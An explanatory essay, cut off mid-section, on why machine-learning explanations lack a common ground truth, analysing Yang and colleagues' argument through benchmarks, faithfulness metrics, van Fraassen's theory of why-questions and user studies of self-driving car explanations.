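# Why explanations of machine learning models have no common ground truth when users want different things

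## Model explanations and how benchmarks score them

Interpretable machine learning, which many papers call explainable AI, tries to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. The models that predict best, especially deep neural networks, often compute their outputs with millions of parameters, and people cannot tell the reason for an output by reading them. Researchers have built many methods that produce explanations, and they would like to rank these methods with a benchmark, as they do image classifiers. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that this cannot work in the usual way because users, such as the engineer and the driver of a self-driving car, differ in what they count as a good explanation. Ground truth here means a reference answer, fixed in advance, for scoring an output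 as right or wrong. A common ground truth would be a single set of reference explanations that serves every user and situation.

An explanation is information a person receives about why a model produced an output or how the model works in general. Explanations can take very different forms.

### Five explanations of one braking

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist and the car's model outputs "brake". The traffic light ahead is green, and a van is parked at the kerb.

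A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. If a driving model uses a short list of measurements, the attribution might be 0.6 for the distance to the cyclist, 0.3 for the car's own speed, 0.1 for the light and 0 for the van. If the model uses camera images, the features are pixels or patches, and the numbers form a heatmap. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving network with such a map built in. The network multiplies each region of the camera frame by an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. The heavily weighted regions are the ones that could have influenced the car's acceleration and change of course.

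A *rationale* drops the numbers and picks out a part of the input as the reason: the patch of the image that contains the cyclist, and nothing else. The form is most common for text, where a rationale is a set of words or sentences. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, require that a rationale be sufficient for the prediction, and they note that it need not contain all the evidence. (Papers on driving often use the word more loosely, for any reason that a model gives in words.)

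A *rule* states conditions under which the output follows. An example is "if an object in the lane is closer than 15 metres and the car is moving faster than 20 km/h, brake". *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) describes an algorithm that extracts such rules from a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of tests on the input. The algorithm follows the path that the input took through the tree and merges repeated tests of the same feature, so "closer than 40 metres" followed by "closer than 15 metres" becomes "closer than 15 metres".

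A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, if the cyclist had been further away, the car would not have braked. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveys methods that produce counterfactuals as edited images. One removes objects from the scene until the decision flips from "Stop" to "Go", another keeps the scene's layout but changes its style, and a third can also move the objects. A single decision to brake has many counterfactuals. The car might also have kept going if the cyclist had been in another lane or the car had been going slower, so somebody has to choose which counterfactual to show.

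The last form is a *sentence in plain language*, such as "the car slows down because a cyclist is ahead". Kim and colleagues trained their network to write such sentences. The training examples came from paid annotators, who watched nearly 7,000 dashcam videos in the role of a driving instructor and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. A passenger needs no training to understand these sentences and can listen to them, which is harder to do with a heatmap.

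All five examples are *local* explanations, since each concerns one output. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance by showing the complete decision tree instead of the single path through it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people want global explanations when they look for bias or scientific insight, and local ones when they need a justification for a particular decision. According to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), global explanations remain scarce for cars in which a single network turns camera images into control commands.

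A separate distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. Some models are readable in themselves, and the explanation is the model or a part of it. For other models, somebody has to add an explanation afterwards with a separate method, which the literature calls *post-hoc*. Yang and colleagues cross the two distinctions and give an example for each combination:

| | Readable in itself | Added afterwards |
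|---|---|---|
| **Global** | A decision tree | A simple "student" model that imitates the complex one |
| **Local** | Attention weights for one input | A heatmap for one input |

They regard everything in the left-hand column as fully faithful to the model, because the explanation is part of the model's mechanism. That seems right for a decision tree but doubtful for attention weights. DeYoung and colleagues cite several studies of text models as evidence that attention weights do not, in general, explain predictions faithfully. The network mixes information from different parts of the input before it applies the weights, so a high weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered.

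### How an ordinary benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four components: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each image is an item, and the digit it shows is the one reference answer. A model's score is its average error on the evaluation set:

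$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ the evaluation set, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its correct digit, and $\ell$ the metric, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model that misclassifies 3 digits in 1,000 scores 0.003 and ranks above one that misclassifies 5, regardless of who reads the leaderboard, because the formula has no term for the reader.

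The score supports a conclusion about new images from the same source only if the evaluation data are independent of the models, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Conclusions beyond that source need further support. ImageNet, the image benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, gives each picture a single label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset from scratch, the models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, since absolute scores do not carry over even between similar datasets.

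A stable ranking can still be the wrong one for a particular user. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that anyone choosing a model by its rank needs a metric that reflects what right and wrong predictions are worth to them. WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, fails this condition for some users because its default metrics penalise errors about storms too lightly. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) makes the same complaint about leaderboards for language models and proposes that they report enough statistics for each user to re-rank the models. Users of ordinary benchmarks already disagree about how much each error matters and what they would give up for a faster model, though they rarely disagree about which answer is correct, such as whether a picture shows a seven.

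### What a benchmark of explanations would need

To work the same way, a benchmark of explanations would need items that each contain a trained model, an input, the model's output and a reference explanation. It would also need a metric for how close a method's explanation comes to the reference. That metric is hard to define because the heatmap, the rule and the sentence about the cyclist have no common unit of comparison. The benchmark's designers can accept only one form of explanation, or they can choose a translation between forms that will favour some methods.

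The reference explanation would also need to be as authoritative as the digit label in MNIST. It would have to be right about the model and right for everyone who relies on the ranking. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that the first requirement is difficult to meet, and open to more than one interpretation, when nobody knows the model's internal reasoning. Yang and colleagues deny that any reference could meet the second.

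Some benchmarks have fixed references. ERASER, for example, collects seven text datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer. It scores a method's rationale by its overlap with the marked one, which is the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. If an annotator marked ten words and a method picked eight, seven of them the same, the overlap is 7/11, or about 0.64, which counts as a match because it exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The references are fairly stable, with agreement between annotators ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured it. But the marks record which words people regard as evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not establish what the model relied on. They prefer to call their leaderboard a "results board" and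 give no metric priority.

A recent counterpart for driving, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), sorts the objects in a traffic scene into three groups. *Active* objects are those whose absence would have changed what the car did, *dormant* objects could begin to matter within half a second, and *distractors* are merely visible. In the braking example, the cyclist is active, a pedestrian about to step off the kerb is dormant, and the parked van is a distractor. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the resulting questions correctly. However, the reference answers describe the scene, so a model can get them right even if its driving depends on something else. Across the models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical relation to the accuracy of the planned trajectories.

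### Faithfulness, plausibility and outcomes

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Some papers, including Yang and colleagues', call it fidelity. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons that people would give or mark themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against conflating the two, since an explanation can have either without the other. Its example is a text generator that learns from human explanations and then writes explanations for another model's decisions. These will sound right, but they are not guaranteed to describe what that model does.

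In current driving models, the written reasoning and the planned path can differ widely. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In simulation, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from lengthwise to broadside. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the car's planned travel distance changed by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the camera image, so they treat the result as supporting evidence only. In a cleaner test, they replaced only the reasoning text, and the planned forward motion changed less than when they altered any of the other inputs they tested. Steering may match the text more closely. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports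 that a model called AutoVLA went to the side its text had stated in 187 of 202 scenes, although the paper's overall finding is that the stated direction does not reliably predict the path.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. If a heatmap for the braking car highlights the parked van, the model may really have reacted to the van, or the heatmap method may have failed. A heatmap that highlights the cyclist is no more reliable, because a faulty method can produce a plausible heatmap for a faulty model. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this case more dangerous because it strengthens trust in a model that does not deserve it.

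An *outcome measure* scores what a person does with an explanation, such as finding a fault or making a better decision. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, distinguish outcome measures from criteria for a good explanation, such as compactness or ease of understanding. One common outcome measure is *simulatability*, how well a person can predict the model's output after seeing the explanation. Yang and colleagues' term *persuasibility* spans outcomes and criteria, since it covers both how useful an explanation is to its users and how satisfying or comprehensible they find it. They hold that one should compare persuasibility only within the same users and tasks. A *user group* is therefore a set of people similar enough in knowledge, goal and situation for an explanation to affect them alike.

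### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by how closely the tests resemble real use, and most later work on evaluation starts from their scheme.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For the braking model, one could give safety engineers a version with known faults and count how many they find with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, the help that an explanation written by another person would have given. These tests are the most direct evidence that an explanation helps its users, but they are expensive because experts' time is scarce and the experiments are hard to design well. The results also apply only to the users and task tested, so showing that explanations help engineers find faults does not show that they help passengers.

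*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can replace experts, which lowers the cost and allows larger samples. The experimenter may show two explanations and ask which is better, show an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, or ask what would have to change to produce a different output. These simplified tasks leave out the purpose of the explanation. Liao and colleagues object that participants often have to pick the "better" explanation without being told what it should be better for. They also cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such prediction tasks were a poor guide to success on real tasks. A person who relies on a model's advice needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and testing whether people can predict its output does not measure that.

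*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people at all. It replaces them with a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in an explanation. Faithfulness has proxies too. ERASER's *comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's confidence after one deletes the rationale from the input:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its original output $j$, and $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale $r$. If the model gave "brake" a probability of 0.95, and 0.30 once the cyclist is gone from the image, the score is 0.65. A computer can repeat this for thousands of inputs at little cost, with no participants to recruit and no ethics board to satisfy.

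The proxy does not measure whether the explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the proxy, though they also allow it when a method is immature or such experiments would be unethical. Proxies are still plentiful because they require few resources. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics of this kind and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The field still has no standard protocol for choosing among them.

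## The argument from differing users, premise by premise

Yang and colleagues make their case in one paragraph of their introduction. They argue that it is "not practical" to evaluate explanations objectively against a common set of ground truth, because users may prefer different explanations in different scenarios. For example, the engineers of a self-driving car may want sophisticated explanations for safety, and the driver may want concise ones because a complex explanation takes too long to absorb while driving. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim for the general claim, but the example is hypothetical, and they report no study of engineers or drivers.

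The same paragraph warns against the opposite mistake of scoring explanations only by how satisfied people are with them. An explanation that people prefer may leave out much of how the system works. Satisfaction may also have little to do with performance. The paragraph cites Lage and colleagues (2019), who found that satisfaction depended largely on response time and had no clear relation to accuracy. It also cites Herman (2017) for the ethical concern that it is wrong to manipulate an explanation to suit its users better. A developer who pursues satisfaction too far ends up persuading users instead of informing them. For example, passengers might be happiest with "the car is keeping you safe", even though they would find it just as reassuring after a fault.

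Yang and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how much they mean to deny. In their abstract they claim only that ground truth for explanations is *rarely* available, and "not practical" could mean only that a common set would take too much work to build. Later they write that explanations have no common ground truth across scenarios. There they add that an explanation has several aspects to score, and they name fidelity, persuasibility and *generalizability*, which is how well the knowledge in an explanation carries over to new cases. If the explanation is a decision tree, for example, one can measure its generalizability as the tree's accuracy on new data. The argument from differing users bears mainly on persuasibility.

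### A reconstruction

Yang and colleagues do not set their argument out in premises. The following version is a reconstruction, and the wording is not theirs:

1. Users and situations differ in which explanation counts as good.
2. What users count as good is what an evaluation should score.
3. No standard independent of users can supply the reference answers.

Therefore, explanations have no common ground truth.

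A comparison with handwritten digits shows that the argument needs all three premises. Suppose some users of a digit classifier want it to read every smudged 1 as a 7. They disagree with other users about what counts as a good output, so something like premise 1 holds for digits. The benchmark is still valid because nobody thinks it should measure whether outputs match what users want, and because the person who wrote the digit knew which one it was.

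Yang and colleagues themselves describe exceptions to premise 1. For what they call uncontentious tasks, such as detecting objects in pictures, they accept evaluating explanations against human annotations. An annotator draws a box around the object, and the benchmark measures how much the highlighted region overlaps with it. They call these annotations "human-grounded truth" and say that the annotations typically stay the same across user groups. That seems right for the cyclist, since an engineer and a driver would draw much the same box. But like the marked words in ERASER, the box doesn't show what the model relied on, or whether a heatmap is any use to a driver at 50 km/h. They add that in complicated tasks the annotations themselves may differ between groups. So premise 1 applies only to some tasks and some uses of an explanation, and one has to check it case by case.

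### When two groups rank explanations in opposite orders

Some differences between users are harmless to a benchmark. If engineers gave two explanations 9 and 6 out of 10, and drivers gave the same two 5 and 3, the groups would disagree about both scores and still agree about the ranking. One leaderboard would serve everybody. To make trouble for a common ranking, the groups' preferences have to reverse, as in these invented scores:

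| | Engineers | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed trace of the model's computation | 9 | 2 |
| One-sentence explanation | 4 | 8 |

A benchmark with one set of reference explanations and one metric gives each explanation a single score, so it ranks the trace above, below, or level with the sentence. None of these rankings fits both groups, and choosing better reference explanations would not change that.

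One could average the groups. If engineers count for a share $w$ of the total and drivers for the rest, then

$$\text{trace} = 9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w, \qquad \text{sentence} = 4w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 4w$$

The trace scores higher when $w$ is greater than 6/11, or about 55%. With equal shares, the sentence wins by 6 to 5.5, and the leaderboard puts an explanation that the engineers rated 4 in first place. Somebody has to choose $w$, and no fact about the car's model determines what it should be. The average also assumes that a 9 from an engineer means the same as a 9 from a driver, which is doubtful if the engineers were scoring help with debugging and the drivers were scoring how quickly they understood.

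Adding a third explanation might reduce the disagreement. If the car spoke the sentence and also stored the trace for later, engineers might rate the combination 10 and drivers 9. Both groups would then rank it first and disagree only about the other two. Whether preferences reverse therefore depends on which explanations are compared, as well as on who the users are.

Even a clear reversal does not prove that ground truth is missing. Users of WeatherBench can disagree about how much storms should count and still accept the same recorded weather. The engineer and the driver may be in a similar position. The trace and the sentence can both be true of the model, and a false sentence would be a bad explanation for both users. The table rules out only a common *ranking by overall quality*. The argument needs premise 3 to conclude that there is no common ground truth.

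### What users like and what serves them

Premise 2 looks inconsistent with the warning about satisfaction. If evaluation should score what users count as good, satisfaction seems to be the right measure, but Yang and colleagues reject it as the sole standard.

The conflict goes away if "good" means that an explanation serves the user's purpose. This reading also fits the example better, because a driver in traffic has no time to read a long trace and would be badly served by one even if they enjoyed it. The numbers in the table should then come from outcome measures, such as how many faults the engineers find and how quickly drivers work out whether they need to take over. Ratings could mislead, since two groups might prefer different explanations but do equally well with both, or they might give similar ratings while one group does much worse with the explanation they all like. Studies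 that compare satisfaction with performance therefore matter a good deal to the argument.

Premise 2 also needs the words "among other things". Yang and colleagues want explanations to be faithful as well as useful, and they point out that an explanation can have value before anyone can use it. Their example is medical diagnosis. A system may explain its output by a feature that doctors don't recognise as a sign of the disease. An evaluation that asked only whether the explanation helped those doctors would mark it down, although the feature might turn out to be a real and unknown part of the disease. (It might also be noise, and they admit that current evaluations have no good way to tell the two apart.)

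Under the weaker, amended premise, an evaluation should score, among other things, how well an explanation serves its user's purpose. That is enough for the argument, because reversing how explanations rank on one component of quality can reverse how they rank overall.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The conclusion that there is "no common ground truth" has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, no single answer key can be used to score the overall quality of an explanation for every user. In the strong version, explanations cannot be evaluated objectively at all, so a good explanation is whatever its recipient accepts.

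The weak conclusion follows if preferences reverse from one user to another and if serving the user is part of an explanation's quality. It requires only a mild form of premise 3, that no standard independent of users settles *overall* quality. This is plausible because overall quality depends partly on how well the explanation serves its user. The strong conclusion requires premise 3 to hold for every aspect of an explanation, including whether it is true.

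Yang and colleagues do not believe that. They define a high-quality explanation as one that scores well on fidelity and generalizability as well as persuasibility. To measure fidelity, they describe deletion tests that involve no users, much like ERASER's comprehensiveness metric. Their proposed evaluation framework puts these tests in a separate tier from tests with users. If an explanation attributes the braking to the parked van, but the model brakes the same way in scene after scene with the van removed, the explanation looks wrong for both the engineer and the driver.

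The weak conclusion also allows for several answer keys. If the only obstacle is that engineers and drivers need different things, a benchmark could have a separate set of reference answers for each group, or it could check truth the same way for everyone and measure usefulness separately for each group. Either option would take more work than one key for everybody, which may be all that "not practical" means.

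### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers of science argued about whether explanation depends on the audience well before anyone tried to explain neural networks. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980), the idea's most influential defender, takes an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson in which four people explain a death on the road. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, but van Fraassen denies that we can simply combine their answers, because each expert holds fixed what another varies. The planner takes the defective brakes as given and claims that a clearer view could have prevented the accident. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and claims the same about better brakes.

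On his account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the words of the question rarely determine it completely. He gives the formal definition in a part of the book reprinted as *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. A why-question has three components:

$$Q = \langle P_k,\; X,\; R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the *topic*, the fact to explain. $X$ is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the *relevance relation*, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$", where $A$ is true and stands in the relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class. The question presupposes that the topic is true and the other members of $X$ are false.

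Whether an answer explains an event depends on the contrast class, even in simple cases. "Because he was hungry" can explain why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple instead of some other fruit.

Now take the question "why did the car brake rather than swerve?" The topic is that the car braked, and the contrast class is {braked, swerved}. Somebody who asks only "why did the car brake?" probably has another contrast in mind, {braked, kept going}. Suppose that besides the cyclist ahead there is a lorry in the oncoming lane, and that the model chooses among three actions with these invented probabilities:

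| Facts taken into account | Brake | Swerve | Keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the cyclist nor the lorry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| The cyclist | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| The cyclist and the lorry | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

For van Fraassen, a good answer *favours* the topic: it shifts probability towards the topic relative to the alternatives. The cyclist changes the odds of braking against keeping going from 1:18 to about 25:1, so "because a cyclist was ahead" is a good answer to the ordinary question. The odds of braking against swerving stay at 1:1, so the same answer doesn't explain why the car braked rather than swerved. Once the cyclist is part of the background, the lorry moves those odds to about 32:1. A benchmark with "the cyclist" as its only reference explanation would mark "the lorry" wrong, although it is the right answer for anyone who wondered why the car did not swerve.

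The relevance relation can vary while the topic and contrast stay the same. An engineer may want to know the mechanism, which is that the planning software gave the swerve a higher expected cost. A passenger may want to know the purpose of braking, which was to stay out of the lorry's path. Van Fraassen has a similar pair of compatible answers to why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps the blood through the arteries" and "to bring oxygen to every part of the body tissue".

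This supports premise 1 better than the engineer and the driver do. Two people with the same expertise, patience and taste can still need different explanations because they are asking different questions. The driver in Yang and colleagues' example could be asking the same question as the engineer and merely lack the time for a long answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* has a comparable case from physics, in which the equations of general relativity explain the bending of starlight to a physicist but mean nothing to a layperson. Van Fraassen's opponents accept such cases, since an answer may be correct even if a listener cannot follow it. An explanation can therefore fail a user by answering someone else's question or by answering the right one in a form the user cannot use, and a single low benchmark score does not show which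 of these happened.

One possible way to avoid this variety is to write down everything. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an "ideal explanatory text", a full account of whatever is relevant to an event, and judged actual explanations by how much information about that text they convey. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, examine whether such a text would supply an objectivity that van Fraassen's account lacks. For the braking car, the nearest equivalent would be a complete record of the network's parameters and every value it computed from that camera frame. The engineer's trace and the driver's sentence would both have to agree with this record, so it could be used to check whether each is true.

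Van Fraassen responds that even an omniscient being would have only the information to answer questions, and would have no explanation until some interest raised one. Developers of neural networks are in a similar position on a small scale, because they can print every parameter and still not know why the car braked. Such a record might show that an answer is false, but it would not settle which of the true answers a given user needs.

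### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

If the questioner's interests fix the relevance relation, the questioner could choose an absurd one. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that nothing in van Fraassen's formal account prevents this, and that for any two true statements there is a context in which one explains the other. In their example, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer.

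Similarly, suppose a passenger in the car believes that number plates determine how cars behave, and this car's plate ends in a 7. The explanation "Because the plate ends in a 7" is true of the plate and stands in the relation that the passenger cares about. If a benchmark had to accept whatever relation its users care about, every explanation method could pass the benchmark for some user, and the strong conclusion would follow.

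Lloyd and Anderson reply that Kitcher and Salmon have misread van Fraassen, who restricts relevance in two stages. Accepted science first determines which factors could be relevant, and the questioner's interests then select among them. Astral influence fails at the first stage, so the question about Kennedy should be rejected. Whether a request is legitimate can change as science changes, but one person's conviction is not enough to change it. In one of their examples, a man declares smoking irrelevant to lung cancer. If his only ground is what a tarot reader told him, he is not entitled to dismiss a question about whether smoking explains a particular case.

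Kitcher and Salmon reply that if van Fraassen adds constraints, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which would contradict his philosophy of science. Lloyd and Anderson think he can avoid this admission, because people can identify objective relations only through the theories they accept. This dispute is about realism, and benchmark designers can leave it open. Both sides agree that astral influence explains nothing, even if a questioner is interested in it.

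Another disagreement matters more for premise 3. In van Fraassen's story, a nobleman builds a tower tall enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace every evening. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. Here the shadow seems to explain the height, which suggests that even the direction of an explanation can depend on context. Kitcher and Salmon object that the nobleman's desire for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. I think most readers will find this convincing once they distinguish the desire from the shadow.

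The argument depends on a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Interests may determine which question somebody asks, or they may determine whether a given statement answers it. Traditional theories of explanation can easily accept the first kind of dependence, and only the second threatens objectivity. The encyclopedia interprets van Fraassen as asserting the second. But his definition makes the relevance relation part of the question, so once somebody has specified the topic, the contrast and the relation, the questioner's interests no longer affect what counts as an answer. In the invented example, if the question is which object raised the model's odds of braking against swerving, the answer is the lorry, whoever asks.

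An answer can be right in this sense even if no single score measures its quality. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic, and whether a rival answer does better or makes it irrelevant. He gives no formula for combining these criteria and doubts that trying to find one is worthwhile.

The reply to Kitcher and Salmon also relies heavily on accepted science. The encyclopedia notes that an appeal to accepted relevance relations gives scientists little guidance when they agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers who explain neural networks are often in that situation. They can inspect every parameter of the braking model and still disagree about whether "important" pixels are those to which the output is most sensitive or those whose removal changes it most. The question "Which part of the image mattered?"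 has no definite answer for a benchmark to store until somebody chooses a definition. If the question is instead "Which of these ten patches, when painted grey, lowers the probability of braking most?", an engineer and a driver who ran the test on the same model and image would get the same answer.

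## What drivers and engineers need from a self-driving car's explanations

Yang and colleagues made up their engineer and driver, but experiments on what a car should tell a real driver are older than their paper. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 university students into a simulator built from a cut-down Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, the car braked on its own. Each student drove with one of four versions of the car's voice:

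- no message
- a *how* message, "Car is braking"
- a *why* message, "Obstacle ahead"
- both, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

The students felt best about the why message and worst about the combined one, yet those who heard the combined message drove most safely. They strayed over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for students who heard only that the car was braking. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" leads drivers to rely on the car for everything, including the steering, which it did not control. They also suggest that the combined message is hard to take in while driving, which makes people anxious. The experiment did not test either idea directly.

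The three-word message did not do better than the seven-word one, so content seems to have mattered more to drivers than length. But all the messages were much shorter than anything an engineer might read, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers would cope with a long explanation.

The messages had a significant effect on only one of six driving measures, straying over the road edge. The other measures included collisions and missed stop signs. Koo and colleagues write that a higher score for feelings means a more positive feeling, but they print the higher mean (15.57 against 11.75) for the message they describe as the least liked. They also print a significance level of p < 0.001 for a test statistic that corresponds to about 0.02. Their text is consistent about which message people disliked, so they more likely made a mistake in describing the scale than reversed the result. Still,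 the evidence that drivers prefer the short "why" message is weaker than the paper suggests.

### Passengers who hear the car's mistakes

The car in that experiment never braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when explanations expose errors. Wearing virtual reality headsets, 39 people each took three simulated drives of about four minutes, in varying order, as passengers who could not take control. On every drive the car announced what it saw and why it acted.

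On one drive, the explanations were vague. They described pedestrians as "road users", everything else that moved as a "vehicle", and a traffic light as a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. On the other two drives, the explanations were specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", but some were wrong. They might describe a car as a van, or say that a green light was switched off. One of these drives had 1 wrong explanation out of 22 and the other had 12 out of 24. Omeiza and colleagues consider the first error rate realistic, but not the second. The mistakes never affected the driving.

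After each drive the passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the drive whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Mean | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

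Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague explanations to make passengers feel safer, because vagueness hides mistakes. But vague explanations made no difference compared with specific ones that contained few mistakes. Specific explanations with many mistakes made passengers significantly more anxious than either of the other two kinds. They also gave passengers a significantly stronger urge to take over than vague explanations did, but not a significantly stronger one than specific explanations with few mistakes.

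In their written comments, ten passengers called the explanations with few errors plausible, while only two said this about the vague ones. Six found the vague ones unintelligible. One asked the car to say whether the light was red or green. Another liked the general wording because it made the car seem to understand its surroundings better. That impression was not well founded, because the vague wording would have been the same if the car had confused a cyclist with a van.

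Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations, particularly when the car's perception is nearly perfect. Passengers' comments tend to support this, but their ratings of safety and anxiety did not differ clearly between the two conditions, and they were not given a choice between them. Every drive included explanations, so the study cannot show whether passengers would prefer none.

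For a busy listener, the specific explanations were effectively no longer than the general ones. For example, "van ahead on my lane" has as many words as "vehicle ahead on my lane". "Concise" in Yang and colleagues' example could mean either brief or sparing with detail, and a driver might want a message that is both brief and specific.

The mistakes in a car's explanations are the most useful part for developers. Omeiza and colleagues note that a log of explanations, matched to the scenes they describe, could help developers improve the car's perception, and that a remote operator could use the errors to recognise when to take over. A developer would presumably learn more from the drive with twelve errors than from the one with vague explanations, which passengers found less upsetting. Developers and passengers would then have opposite preferences, as the argument requires, but only the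 passengers' preference was measured.

### What passengers ask when they have time

Both of those experiments fixed in advance what the car would talk about. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) describes a study in which participants asked the car their own questions. Seventeen licensed drivers watched six half-minute clips filmed through a windscreen and were told to imagine being passengers in a fully autonomous car. Two clips were uneventful, two contained a near-crash and two a crash. After each clip, participants could type questions to the car, and a researcher pretending to be the car typed the answers.

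The participants asked more than 300 questions, about three per clip. Many wanted to know what state the car was in and why it behaved as it did. After an incident, participants also contested the car's decisions, which Molaei and colleagues interpret as an attempt to repair their trust. Others asked what such cars can do and how they work in general. Those questions call for a global explanation, which Yang and colleagues' example suggests an engineer would want.

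A second study, with 83 participants, tested whether answering people's questions helps them understand the car's decisions. One group only watched the clips. Another also read a fixed text that described and justified the decisions, a third could ask questions instead, and the last had both the text and the chance to ask. All participants then took a test of how well they understood the decisions. The group with both did better than the group that only watched and the group that could only ask questions. Molaei and colleagues do not claim that it also did better than the group that only read the text, so the experiment is better evidence for giving passengers a prepared explanation plus answers than for waiting until they ask.

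Both studies are limited because people were driving the cars in the clips, which come from a large study of ordinary drivers. No planning software made the decisions that participants asked about, so the answers could not be faithful or unfaithful to a model. The studies show what people want to know and whether an explanation helps them follow events, but they cannot show whether people would notice that an explanation was wrong about the car's software.

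People also care about the purpose of a car's actions. Gyevnar and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain a car's behaviour in 14 scenarios and had 382 people rate the explanations. The raters rated explanations by purpose higher than counterfactual ones. For the braking car with a lorry in the oncoming lane, that would mean putting "it braked to stay out of the lorry's path" above "it would have swerved if the other lane had been empty". The raters were judging explanations without having to repair a car. An engineer might well prefer the counterfactual, because it describes a change that the engineer can test.

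### A network that ties the car's plan to concepts

An explanation can satisfy a passenger without having anything to do with how the car made its decision. In September 2026, Eoin Kenny, Momchil Tomov, Julie Shah and colleagues from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published a method in *Nature* that is meant to rule this out, and they tested it on a real car. Their *concept-wrapper network*, or CW-Net, is a module for a car's *planner*, the neural network that chooses the car's path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it works as follows:

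1. The planner takes in data from cameras and laser sensors and condenses them into an internal summary of the surroundings. The summary consists of numbers that people cannot interpret.
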